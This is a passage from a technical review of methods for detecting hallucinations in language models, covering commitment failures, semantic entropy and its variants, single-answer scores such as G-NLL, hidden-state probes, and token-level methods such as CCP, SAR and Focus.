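Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if P_mass for the right concept was at least 0.2 at the first token. They tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 3,000 questions each. Between 16 and 47 percent of the wrong answers were commitment failures, and the share grew with model size. The last two columns of the table divide these failures by whether the wrong answer's first token could also begin the right answer.

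| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | First token does not fit | First token fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 | 372 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 | 539 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 | 663 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 | 317 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 | 479 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 | 610 |

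The cutoff of 0.2 is somewhat arbitrary. With a cutoff of 0.4, the share drops to 37 percent for the largest Llama and 7 percent for the smallest, so the trend remains. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models "also misfire more often on what they know".

### Did the model know?

The weak point is the inference from a first token's probability to knowledge of the answer. In about 80 percent of commitment failures, the model began with a token of the right answer and then went wrong, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" where the answer was Adam Smith. At the first token, all the probability of "Adam" counts toward Adam Smith, even though other names also begin with "Adam". A model that gave Adam Levine a probability of 0.6 and Adam Smith a probability of 0 would still have a P_mass of 0.6 for Adam Smith. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate these cases.

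The cathedral example has the same weakness. "Saint" and "St" also begin Saint Isaac's Cathedral and many other names. If more than 0.189 of the 0.501 came from such names, "Mos" would rightly rank above Saint Basil's. An appendix lists "The" among the most probable first tokens of the two smallest Qwen models, and "The" would count toward any answer with an accepted wording that starts with it.

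In the largest models, the second token usually fits too, in 77 percent of these cases for Qwen 72B and 83 percent for Llama 70B. Yeom and colleagues illustrate this with "George Washington Carver" where the answer was George Washington, another pair of names that share a beginning. But the grading accepts an answer if it matches an accepted wording as a substring. If that means the wording must appear somewhere in the answer, "George Washington Carver" would have counted as right. Some of the real cases may instead be right answers in a wording that the datasets don't list.

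A better test is to give the model the correct first token and see whether it can finish the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, did this with 16 open models, using only answers of at least two tokens. Supplying the first token corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. They then split the errors by whether that token was already among the model's candidates, the most probable first tokens that together hold 95 percent of the probability.

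| Errors corrected by the right first token | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Right start among the candidates | 54% | 50% |
| Right start not among them | 40% | 45% |

So even when the right first token was among the model's candidates, supplying it let the model finish the answer only about half the time, not much more often than when the token wasn't a candidate. This doesn't test commitment failures exactly, because a candidate can have a probability far below 0.2. The token's rank mattered more. Supplying the right token corrected about two thirds of the errors when it was the model's second to fifth choice, compared with under a third when it ranked below the top thousand.

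Some of the corrected answers may be guesses, since the token is also a hint. A person told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" could guess Paris. Sok and colleagues checked this on questions where the right start was not among the candidates. They compared the right start with a wrong one that led to the same type of answer and had about the same probability. The models continued more confidently from the right start in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance. So the models have some information about answers they fail to produce, though the effect is modest.

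In a separate paper with the same main title, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) found an even larger gap between starting an answer and finishing it. They tested eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions where the model had not ranked the right first token highest. They adjusted the model's last internal state to give that token as much support as it typically has when the model succeeds. This produced the right first token in 83 to 92 percent of cases, but the full answer was right in only 30 to 38 percent. Some of the recovered tokens also begin another entity's name.

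The evidence on commitment failures is contradictory for longer answers. Yeom and colleagues also had Qwen3.5 9B answer in full sentences and measured P_mass at the point where the answer appears. In their main text, P_mass averages 0.77 for wrong answers, but in an appendix on what seems to be the same experiment, it stays near zero.

For these reasons, 47 percent is a poor estimate of how often a large model knows the correct answer when it gives a wrong one. The behavioral tests in WikiProfile are better evidence of recall failures because they require the model to produce the whole answer.

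### Sharper wrong answers in large models

Competition between wordings can decide the first token only in the remaining fifth of commitment failures, where that token doesn't fit the right answer. These make up 3 to 10 percent of all wrong answers.

Yeom and colleagues first explain these cases by dispersion. In Qwen3.5 9B, the right answer's most probable token had an average probability of 0.26 in these failures and 0.78 when the model answered correctly. But the two groups were matched only in having a P_mass of at least 0.2, and their average P_mass differed just as much, at about 0.26 and 0.79. Nearly all the probability of the right answer was therefore on one token in both groups. The right answer had less total probability in the failures, as Yeom and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix.

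Two ratios show how this changes with model size. The first is the probability of the right answer's most likely token divided by the total probability of the right answer, which is 1 if there is no splitting. The second is the wrong token's probability divided by the same total. The table gives the median of each ratio for the failures in which the first token doesn't fit. Base models are models without instruction tuning.

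| Model | Best token's share of the right answer | Wrong token relative to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, base | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Llama 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 1.13 |
| Llama 70B, base | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.99 | 1.45 |
| Qwen 72B, base | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 72B, instruction-tuned | 1.00 | 1.65 |

In the large instruction-tuned models, splitting at the first token has almost disappeared, and the wrong token has more probability than all the wordings of the right answer together. When the second ratio is above 1, adding up the wordings can't change the first choice. The median is above 1 in all nine instruction-tuned models, so merging the wordings could fix at most half of these failures. For Llama 70B, that is at most about 5 percent of its wrong answers. The ratio for Saint Basil's is only 0.62, so that example is unusually favorable to the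 idea of competition.

Yeom and colleagues grouped the 50 most probable tokens before choosing, and the actual benefit was much smaller. Grouping corrected the first token in 2.4 percent of these failures for Llama 70B (about four questions) and 1.8 percent for Qwen 72B (about two). In the base versions, it corrected 5.7 percent for Llama and 6.7 percent for Qwen. Grouping might do somewhat better if it put "Saint" and "C" together as beginnings of names for the same cathedral.

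The wrong token's average probability rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the instruction-tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. It stayed near 0.3 in the base versions of the smallest and largest models, so Yeom and colleagues attribute the increase to instruction tuning and not to size alone. The wrong token does not seem to rank first mainly because it is a common word. Ruscio and Thompson found that the models' baseline preferences favored the wrong token in 67 to 82 percent of failures and were linked to word frequency, but removing the component associated with frequency recovered the right token in only 2 to 5 percent of failures.

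### What this means for a monitor

Splitting probability across wordings matters most for a monitor that scores whole strings. Even if the first token is settled, the rest of the answer can vary, for example by adding a first name or a title. The trivia study described earlier found that such variation is common even in short answers. A low probability for the full string is therefore weak evidence of ignorance, and a monitor that relies on it will flag answers that the model would give every time in different words. The usual way to correct for this is to sample several answers and group them by meaning.

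When a large instruction-tuned model gives a short answer, a low probability on the first token is much less likely to come from several wordings of the same answer. It usually means that the model split its probability between different answers. The model may still have some knowledge of the fact, since it can often finish the right answer when given the start.

In large models, the opposite error is more serious: a wrong answer can have low surprisal. A wrong token with a probability of 0.31 has a surprisal of 1.7 bits, and one with a probability of 0.57 has 0.8 bits. A threshold of 1 bit would flag the first and miss the second. Merging wordings wouldn't help, because it can only raise the wrong answer's probability.

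## Measuring uncertainty over meanings

Semantic entropy, introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. It requires no advance list of possible wordings, no labeled answers and no extra training. But it takes several times as much computation as producing one answer, and recent comparisons have produced conflicting results on whether it detects errors better than the probability of that one answer.

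### From several answers to one score

The first step is to sample N answers, usually five to ten. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, from almost greedy decoding near 0 to the model's own probabilities at 1. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at 0.5. Lower temperatures made the answers less varied, and higher ones made them less accurate.

The second step is to group the answers by meaning. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment model classifies a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither, and two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. The model's input must include the question as well, because "Paris" by itself makes no claim that could entail "The capital of France is Paris". To save work, the program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group and starts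 a new group if none matches. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, and the entailment model is small, so most of the computation goes into generating the answers.

The last step is to give each group a probability and take the entropy. The counting version uses the group's share of the answers:

P(group) = answers in the group / N

The probability-weighted version adds up the model's own probabilities for the different strings in the group, then divides by the total for all the strings sampled:

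P(group) = Σ P(string) in the group / Σ P(string) in all groups

Each string counts once here, however often the model produced it. In both versions,

semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × log₂ P(group)

The counting version also works for models whose token probabilities are unavailable. The weighted version uses more information, but long strings have tiny probabilities, so many programs replace a string's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, tested the weighted version with and without this change and could not tell which was better.

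Kuhn and colleagues wrote their estimate differently, as the average of −log P(group) over the groups found. If each group counts equally, this average overstates the entropy whenever one group dominates. For two groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 1.74 bits, while the entropy is 0.47 bits.

### Ten answers to one question

Suppose a model answers the question about Stanisław Lem's birthplace ten times, with these invented results.

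| Answer | Times sampled | Probability of the string |
|---|---|---|
| Lviv | 4 | 0.30 |
| Lwów | 2 | 0.15 |
| In Lviv | 1 | 0.03 |
| Kraków | 2 | 0.24 |
| Vilnius | 1 | 0.08 |

The first three strings entail one another, so there are three groups. Counting gives the groups probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 1.16 bits. Without grouping, the five strings have an entropy of 2.12 bits, so nearly half of that entropy comes from differences in wording.

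For the weighted version, the strings in the Lviv group add up to 0.48, and all five strings add up to 0.80. The other 0.20 belongs to strings that the model did not produce. Dividing each group's total by 0.80 gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a semantic entropy of 1.30 bits. The two versions differ because the model produced "Kraków" slightly less often than expected from its probability.

### Results since 2023

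Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters, using ten samples per question. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, where each question comes with a passage to answer from. Both scores were higher than those of entropy over strings. The number of groups alone had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA. The ten samples there formed an average of 3.9 groups when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. The main comparison left out the simplest alternative, the probability of a single answer.

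Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal published a journal version in *Nature* in 2024, which added the counting variant and became the standard reference. The method is meant to detect only confabulations, which are errors that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next, not all hallucinations.

Newer tests give lower and much more variable scores. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 methods. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy's scores ranged from 0.70 on the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.81 on Llama 3.2 3B. On school mathematics, where the models had to answer without working through the problem, it scored between 0.46 and 0.60. The two methods that did best across seven performance measures score the similarity of the sampled answers without sorting them into strict groups.

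*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with five samples per question. Semantic entropy averaged between 0.59 and 0.66 across eight question-answering datasets on four Llama and Qwen models. Even these scores may be too high. Many of the more than 500 scores in the main table are close to 0.5, but none is below it. Some weak detectors should fall below 0.5 by chance, so the benchmark may have reversed any scores that did.

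In *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.595 on seven benchmarks pooled together. A classifier that combined it with other signals, using 31 features in total, reached 0.81, but this comparison overstates the benefit of combining signals. Hallucination rates ranged from 27 to 85 percent across the benchmarks, so a classifier can do well on the pool partly by recognizing which benchmark a question comes from. When Bera and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on one benchmark at a time, its AUROC never exceeded 0.75. Semantic entropy was also not the best single signal, since another entropy score had an AUROC of 0.28, which would be 0.72 with its sign reversed.

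### Errors that every sample repeats

Semantic entropy can only detect an error if the model sometimes gives a different answer. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, had Llama 3 8B answer SQuAD questions ten times each. For about 12 percent of its hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. The semantic entropy of those errors is zero, the same as for correct answers the model gives every time, so no entropy threshold can separate the two.

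Taking more samples barely helps. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.99, all ten of ten samples will give that answer about 90 percent of the time. The trivia experiments on commitment failures found that large instruction-tuned models often put most of their probability on one wrong token. Unanswerable questions have a similar effect. Bera and colleagues report that Mistral 7B consistently made up answers to them instead of declining, and that every uncertainty signal performed close to chance.

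A decomposition by Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, shows what is missing. They imagine all the models that the training data could reasonably have produced, and split the uncertainty about an answer into two parts:

total uncertainty = entropy of this model's answers + average divergence from the other models

Suppose one model always answers "Kraków", while others trained on the same data spread their answers over several cities. The first part is zero for that model, but the second is large. Semantic entropy estimates only the first part. Estimating the second would require comparing many versions of a model with billions of parameters, which is rarely practical.

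Li, Dai and Li tried to make the errors less uniform by changing the model. They fine-tuned three models on questions paired with several differently worded correct answers, then trained them to prefer a varied list of answers to a repetitive one. After this training, the wording of the answers varied more in all cases, but their meaning became less consistent mainly when the model was hallucinating. Averaged over three models and three datasets, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.71 to 0.76. But fine-tuning with one answer per question raised it to 0.74, so only about half of the gain came from the varied answers. The method also requires changing the model, which most people who monitor a model cannot do.

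### When the grouping goes wrong

The entailment model sometimes splits answers that mean the same thing, which increases semantic entropy and may cause a monitor to raise a false alarm. It can also merge answers that differ in meaning, which lowers the entropy and may cause the monitor to miss an error.

An entailment model may fail to match different names for the same thing, because the spelling of "Lemberg" doesn't show that it is Lviv. In the example of ten answers, a model that didn't recognize "Lwów" as Lviv would make four groups instead of three, and semantic entropy would rise from 1.16 to 1.76 bits. Technical vocabulary can cause a model either to split one meaning or to merge two. It might separate "paracetamol" from "acetaminophen", which are the same drug, or group "hyperkalemia" with "hypokalemia", which are opposite conditions whose names differ by two letters. If five answers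 named one condition and five the other, merging them would lower semantic entropy from 1 bit to 0.

Differences in detail split answers into separate groups even when the entailment model works correctly. If some answers date the first Moon landing to "1969" and others to "July 1969", "July 1969" entails "1969" but not vice versa. The rule therefore separates them, although they don't conflict.

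Kuhn and colleagues checked the grouping by hand on 300 answers and found it 92.7 percent accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5 percent on CoQA. These were mostly short answers to general questions, and the entailment model was trained on English sentence pairs, so the figures are weak evidence of accuracy on specialized text. The shortcut of comparing each answer with one member of a group is also risky, because it assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. A classifier's judgments don't always follow this rule, even though it holds for meanings, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers.

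### Questions with several right answers

A model prompted ten times to name a moon of Jupiter might output Io four times, Europa three times, Ganymede twice and Callisto once. Every answer is right, but the semantic entropy is 1.85 bits, higher than in the example about Lem, where three of the ten answers were wrong. The answers are grouped correctly, but grouping by meaning can't distinguish variation among right answers from uncertainty about which answer is right.

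Yes-or-no questions have the opposite problem. The entropy over two possible answers can't exceed 1 bit, however little the model knows. Bera and colleagues found that even their combined detector scored only 0.54 on a set of yes-or-no questions. A monitor that applies one threshold to all questions will therefore flag too many questions that have several good answers and too few yes-or-no questions.

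### Getting more from fewer samples

The counting version is crude when there are few samples. With two, the score can only be 0 or 1 bit. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.7, all the samples will give that answer 17 percent of the time with five samples and 3 percent with ten.

Ciosek and colleagues estimate semantic entropy in a Bayesian way, treating the probabilities of the meanings as unknown. They start from a prior that treats all K possible meanings alike, and update it with the number of answers in each group. Every possible set of probabilities has its own entropy, and the estimate is the average of these entropies, weighted by how plausible each set is. For a given K, this average is

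estimate = ψ(Kα + N + 1) − Σ [(α + c) / (Kα + N)] × ψ(α + c + 1)

where c is the number of answers in a group, α is the strength of the prior, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. (The formula gives natural units, and dividing by 0.693 turns them into bits.) With three possible meanings and α = 1, two matching answers give an estimate of 1.13 bits and ten matching answers give 0.68. The counting version gives 0 both times and so ignores how much more convincing ten answers are than two.

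The estimator also uses the model's string probabilities as lower limits. In the example about Lem, the strings for Lviv add up to 0.48, so the probability of that meaning must be at least 0.48, and any set of probabilities that violates this drops out. This makes even one sample useful, since a single string with a probability near 1 leaves almost no room for entropy. Nobody knows K in advance, so the program learns how many meanings to expect from a separate set of training questions. It can also take more samples for hard questions, stopping when the variance of its estimate is small enough. (The paper prints this stopping rule with the inequality reversed.)

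Ciosek and colleagues tested the method on three instruction-tuned models and four datasets, with 800 test questions for each combination. The table shows the average AUROC over the twelve combinations for fixed numbers of samples.

| Method | Two samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Bayesian | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The Bayesian version with two samples nearly matched the counting version with five. When the program set the number of samples itself, it needed 41 percent fewer on average to match the earlier estimates. Better estimation does not help detect errors that every sample repeats, because the uncertainty over meanings is low for those errors.

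### Predicting semantic entropy from hidden states

A trained probe avoids the extra samples and needs only one pass through the model. Kossen and colleagues train a linear classifier on a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. For each training question, they store the hidden state from one greedy answer, draw ten more answers at temperature 1, and calculate semantic entropy by counting. They then label each question as high or low in semantic entropy, choosing the cutoff that makes the scores within each group as similar as possible, and train the probe to predict the label. They don't need to know the right answers to do this.

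The probes predicted high semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the task. They were almost as accurate when applied to the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. In one test, Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent, its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although the probe had not been trained on questions with passages.

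The main alternative is a probe trained directly on whether answers are right. On the kinds of question used in training, it did about as well as the semantic entropy probes. On new tasks, the semantic entropy probes' AUROC was 2.2 to 10.5 points higher, depending on the model and answer length. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is easier to read from its hidden states than whether its answers are true, which depends on the outside world. The semantic entropy probes still did worse than actual sampling on new tasks.

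In *OpenHalDet*, the probes scored 0.81 on question answering with Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.65 and 0.73 with the other three models. On three of the four models, they detected hallucinations better than the semantic entropy they were trained to predict. This may be because training on many questions averages out the noise of five samples, or because the probes learn which kinds of question the model gets wrong. The benchmark trained and tested its probes on the same datasets, so its results are consistent with either explanation. A probe trained on correct and incorrect answers did at least as well on all four models, which fits the earlier results on familiar tasks.

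### The case for a single answer

Aichberger and colleagues argue that one greedy answer can be enough. Their score, G-NLL, is just its total surprisal:

G-NLL = −Σ log P(most probable token at each step)

The score is not divided by length. It takes almost no extra computation because the model has to produce an answer anyway. It also needs no entailment model and gives the same result every time.

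The theoretical argument starts from scoring rules, which grade a forecast against what actually happens. If the penalty is the surprisal of the outcome, a model's expected penalty under its own distribution is its entropy. If the penalty is 1 when the outcome differs from the most probable one and 0 otherwise, the expected penalty is

1 − P(most probable string)

Both rules are legitimate ways to grade a forecast, so there is no special reason to treat entropy as the right measure of uncertainty. The second rule requires only the probability of the most probable string. Greedy decoding does not always find that string, but it usually comes close.

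The highest string probability is also easier to estimate than the entropy. Entropy depends on a long tail of improbable strings, which ten samples mostly miss. Aichberger and colleagues simulated a miniature language with 20 tokens and strings of four tokens, so they could calculate the true values. Greedy decoding usually gave an accurate estimate of the highest string probability, while estimates of the entropy over strings varied substantially even with several samples.

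Another advantage is that G-NLL scores the answer the user will see. Semantic entropy is calculated for the question, not for a particular answer, so its value is the same whether the model answers "Lviv" or "Kraków".

Aichberger and colleagues tested six models on trivia, search queries and simple arithmetic. Across 18 combinations of model, answer length and grading method, G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best version of semantic entropy, which counted ten samples. G-NLL scored highest in 13 of the 18 combinations, and its lead was statistically significant in five. Semantic entropy scored highest in all three combinations for the largest instruction-tuned model, which has 70 billion parameters.

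Like every score based on a single string, G-NLL still can't account for different wordings of the same answer. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a version that would use the probability of the most probable meaning, but this version would again require several samples.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Other studies that compared single-answer scores with semantic entropy reached conflicting results. The table shows their AUROC scores. To score a single answer, *OpenHalDet* uses perplexity, Ciosek and colleagues use the log-probability of an answer sampled at a temperature of 0.1, and the others use the probability of the whole string.

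| Study | Model | Questions | Single answer | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aichberger and colleagues | Six models | Three sets | 0.721 | 0.707 |
| Ou and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | TriviaQA | 0.847 | 0.753 |
| Ou and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.597 | 0.814 |
| Ciosek and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.614 | 0.775 |
| Ciosek and colleagues | Mistral Small 24B | TriviaQA | 0.672 | 0.688 |
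| *OpenHalDet* | Llama 3.2 3B | Eight sets | 0.712 | 0.660 |
| *OpenHalDet* | Qwen3 14B | Eight sets | 0.672 | 0.587 |

Which method does better clearly depends on the model. In the tests by Ou and colleagues, the same two methods ranked in opposite orders for Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B on the same trivia benchmark, with gaps of 9 and 22 points. The Llama result is probably not a fluke, since Ciosek and colleagues found much the same. Answer style may explain the difference, though neither study tested this. If a model adds optional words to its answers, much of the surprisal comes from those words, and grouping by meaning removes it.

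The questions matter too. The order reverses for Llama 3.2 3B in *OpenHalDet*, probably because of its mix of questions. Two of the eight sets are multiple-choice, so their answers have hardly any differences in wording to merge, and several others supply a passage from which the model can copy its answer. The use of perplexity, which corrects for length, doesn't explain the reversal, because perplexity scored only 0.606 for the same model in the tests by Ou and colleagues. Having only five samples doesn't explain it either, since Ciosek and colleagues also used five.

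The effect of answer length varies between models. Longer answers should favor semantic entropy because full sentences can be worded in more ways. In the tests by Aichberger and colleagues, semantic entropy did best on full sentences for three of the six models. But for two models without instruction tuning, G-NLL led by 5 and 8 points, its largest leads in any of the tests. No method did well on full sentences, with AUROCs of 0.65 or less.

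How researchers judge correctness also affects the result. Aichberger and colleagues graded short answers in two ways, by word overlap with a reference answer and by a large language model's judgment. With word overlap, G-NLL led the best sampling method by an average of 1.3 points over the six models. With the language model as judge, the lead was 0.5 points, and both methods' scores were about 0.1 lower. Grading by word overlap can mark a right answer wrong because its wording is unusual. Unusual wording also has low probability, so G-NLL gets credit for predicting these grading errors. The differences are about as large as the margins of error, so this explains at most a small part of the disagreement.

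Neither the single-answer score nor semantic entropy is better in general, so someone building a monitor would have to compare them on the intended model and questions. The single-answer score is the natural one to try first because it needs almost no extra compute. Semantic entropy is worth the additional compute when a model's wording varies a lot, as it may for Llama 3.2 3B.

### Asking the same question differently

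Grouping answers by meaning makes a score insensitive to how the answer is worded, but it does not show whether the answer changes when the question is reworded. A model might always answer "Lviv" when asked where Lem was born, and always "Kraków" when asked to name his birthplace. Semantic entropy is then 0 bits for each wording, but pooling equal numbers of answers from the two wordings gives an entropy of 1 bit.

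This can be measured by asking the question in several ways, sampling answers to each, and grouping them all together. The entropy of the pooled answers then has two parts:

pooled entropy = average entropy within each wording + disagreement between wordings

Ordinary semantic entropy measures only the first part. The second can reveal an error that every sample repeats, but only if the model avoids that error under another wording. It can also raise false alarms if a rephrasing slightly changes the question's meaning.

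Ou and colleagues call variation of this kind input uncertainty and list several methods that both change the prompt and sample repeatedly. But none of the 16 methods they tested on direct answers does this, so their ranking doesn't show whether changing the prompt helps.

Bera and colleagues included a simple form of rephrasing in their detector. Mistral 7B rephrased each question once and answered the new version, and the detector measured how similar that answer was to the original one. This feature ranked eleventh of 31, with 2.6 percent of total importance, compared with 11.5 percent for semantic entropy from 20 samples. This is only weak evidence against rephrasing, because one rephrasing is a small sample and related features share importance.

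The WikiProfile comparison of close and conversational phrasings doesn't settle the matter either, because it measured only overall success rates. A direct test would count how many of the errors that persist across ten samples change when the question is rephrased.

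## Finding the doubtful name or number in a long answer

Semantic entropy gives a whole answer one score. That is enough for a short answer like "Lviv", but a biography contains dozens of names, dates and titles, and the reader can't tell from one score which of them to check. Drawing more samples doesn't solve this, because ten biographies of the same person may cover different facts in a different order. A monitor for long answers has to score each token and then combine the token scores into a score for each name or claim.

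Raw surprisal gives every token a score, but that score also rises for all the harmless reasons described so far. Three methods try to correct for some of them. Claim-conditioned probability changes which alternatives count against a word, SAR changes how much each token counts, and Focus combines several corrections.

### Comparing a word only with its rivals

Fadeeva and colleagues built claim-conditioned probability (CCP) into a pipeline for checking biographies. GPT-4 splits the text into short claims, such as "Lem was born in 1921", and matches each claim to the words that express it. The pipeline then scores those words and highlights the claims whose combined score passes a threshold. A word that belongs to both a reliable and an unreliable claim stays unmarked.

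The score is meant to ignore both the choice of topic and the choice of wording. It estimates the probability of the chosen meaning, given that the model is making this type of claim at all. If every meaning belongs to only one type of claim, this is

P(meaning | claim type, context) = P(meaning | context) / P(claim type | context)

To estimate the two parts, the program takes the ten most probable words at that position and substitutes each for the word the model chose. An entailment model then compares the two versions. An alternative that entails the original has the same meaning, one that contradicts it is a rival claim of the same type, and one that does neither belongs to some other type of claim and drops out. This gives

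CCP(word) = Σ P(entailing alternatives) / Σ P(entailing or contradicting alternatives)

where the chosen word itself counts as entailing. Function words such as "in" get a CCP of 1. The uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus the product of the CCPs of its words.

Take the sentence "Lem was born in Lviv in 1921", with invented probabilities.

| Chosen word | Entailing | Contradicting | Neither | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
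| Lviv | Lviv 0.30, Lwów 0.20 | Kraków 0.05 | 1921 0.25, September 0.20 | 0.50/0.55 = 0.91 |
| 1921 | 1921 0.60 | 1922 0.20, 1920 0.10 | September 0.05, a 0.05 | 0.60/0.90 = 0.67 |

The city has a lower probability than the year (0.30 against 0.60), but most of the remaining probability for the city goes to another name for the same place and to giving the date first. CCP counts neither against "Lviv", so the year becomes the more doubtful of the two. If the other words in the two claims have a CCP of 1, the uncertainty is 0.09 for the birthplace and 0.33 for the birth year.

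The result depends on the entailment model. If the model classified "Lwów" as contradicting "Lviv", the city's CCP would fall to 0.30/0.55 ≈ 0.55, and the city would again look more doubtful than the year.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on English biographies written by four models, using an automatic fact-checker called FActScore to label the claims. CCP's AUROC was 0.58 to 0.71, depending on the model, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for plain probability. When people labeled 100 claims by Vicuna 13B, CCP scored 0.78, plain probability 0.67, and FActScore 0.72, even though FActScore looks claims up in Wikipedia. Only about 30 of those claims were false, so the ranking is uncertain. CCP's entailment model added only 3 to 8 percent to the running time.

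### Weighting tokens by relevance

SAR leaves each token's surprisal alone and changes its weight. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, start from the answer "density of an object" to a question about the ratio of mass to volume. "Density" carries the meaning, but "of" can have the highest surprisal. To find out how much a token matters, the program deletes it and measures how similar the shortened answer is to the original:

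relevance(token) = 1 − similarity(answer, answer without the token)

A separate model rates the similarity from 0 to 1, with the question included in both texts. The relevances then serve as weights:

SAR = Σ [relevance(token) / total relevance] × surprisal(token)

Suppose the four words have surprisals of 0.5, 4, 1 and 0.5 bits, for an average of 1.5. If their relevances are 0.7, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.2, the weighted average is only 0.7 bits, because "of" has little weight.

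Duan and colleagues tested four chat models on two sets of short questions. Weighting the tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.644 for average surprisal and 0.675 for summed surprisal. The full method, which also compares several sampled answers with one another, reached 0.724. That comparison alone reached 0.727, so token weights added nothing to it. Comparing answers therefore improved detection most, but it can't locate an error within an answer.

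Deleting one token at a time works badly for names of several words. Removing either "Santa" or "Cruz" from a text that mentions "Santa Cruz" barely changes its meaning, so neither word gets much weight, even if the place is wrong.

### Keywords and carried-over doubt

*Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Focus, a method based on how people check facts. It scores only keywords, which are nouns and named entities such as people, places and dates. spaCy, a standard language-processing program, finds them.

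Focus then corrects the probabilities in two ways. The first is to insert the type of entity before the name or number and recalculate. After "Caquatto was born in", for example, a model may give "1992" a low probability because the sentence could also continue with a town, such as West Chester or Coral Springs. Once Focus inserts the type (here, a date), the three most probable words are all related to dates, and the probability of "West" falls to 0.03. Dropping the neutral alternatives in CCP has much the same purpose.

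The other correction multiplies each probability by the token's inverse document frequency (IDF), which favors rare tokens:

p̂(token) = P(token) × idf(token) / Σ P(v) × idf(v)

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose "Lviv" has a probability of 0.2 and an IDF of 10. If the rest of the probability is on common words with an IDF of 1, the corrected probability is 2/2.8, or 0.71. If the rest is on other cities that are just as rare, it stays at 0.2. The formula therefore removes most of the competition from common words and keeps competition between equally rare names.

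Each keyword gets a basic score, with the entropy in bits and calculated from the corrected probabilities:

h(token) = −ln p̂(token) + 2^entropy

The second term is the number of equally likely options that would give the same entropy. With a thousand equally likely options, the second term is 1,000 and the first is only 6.9. When the distribution is wide, the score therefore depends almost entirely on the spread and hardly on which token the model picked.

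Finally, Focus passes doubt forward. One generated biography states that the gymnast Mackenzie Caquatto competed at the 2012 Summer Olympics, which is false, and repeats it two sentences later. The second "2012" has a much higher probability than the first, because the model is copying its own error. Focus therefore adds to each keyword a share of the scores of earlier keywords:

total(token) = h(token) + γ × Σ w × total(earlier keyword)

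The weights w add up to 1 and reflect the model's attention to each earlier keyword. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so doubt decreases as it passes from one keyword to the next.

Zhang and colleagues tested Focus on sentences and passages that GPT-3 had written about people. This test shows whether a method can find a wrong sentence, but not whether it can find the wrong word in it.

### A test on 157 biographies

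*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tested all three methods on single names and words. Its dataset, HalluEntity, contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and divided into 18,785 "entities", a broad term here that covers "March 9, 1941" and "strategic thinking" but also "he" and "on". Biographies average 120 entities, and entities average 1.63 words.

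The labels come from an earlier dataset that breaks each biography into short facts and records whether Wikipedia supports them. GPT-4o transferred these labels from the facts to the entities in them, and the researchers checked its work. For example, if "He was born on March 9, 1941" is true and "He was born in Ramos Mejia" is false, the date is labeled correct and the town hallucinated. Neutral words such as "he" are never labeled hallucinated. Fifteen percent of the entities are hallucinated.

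Yeh and colleagues scored every biography with 17 open models and averaged the token scores over each entity. For each method, they chose the threshold with the highest F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

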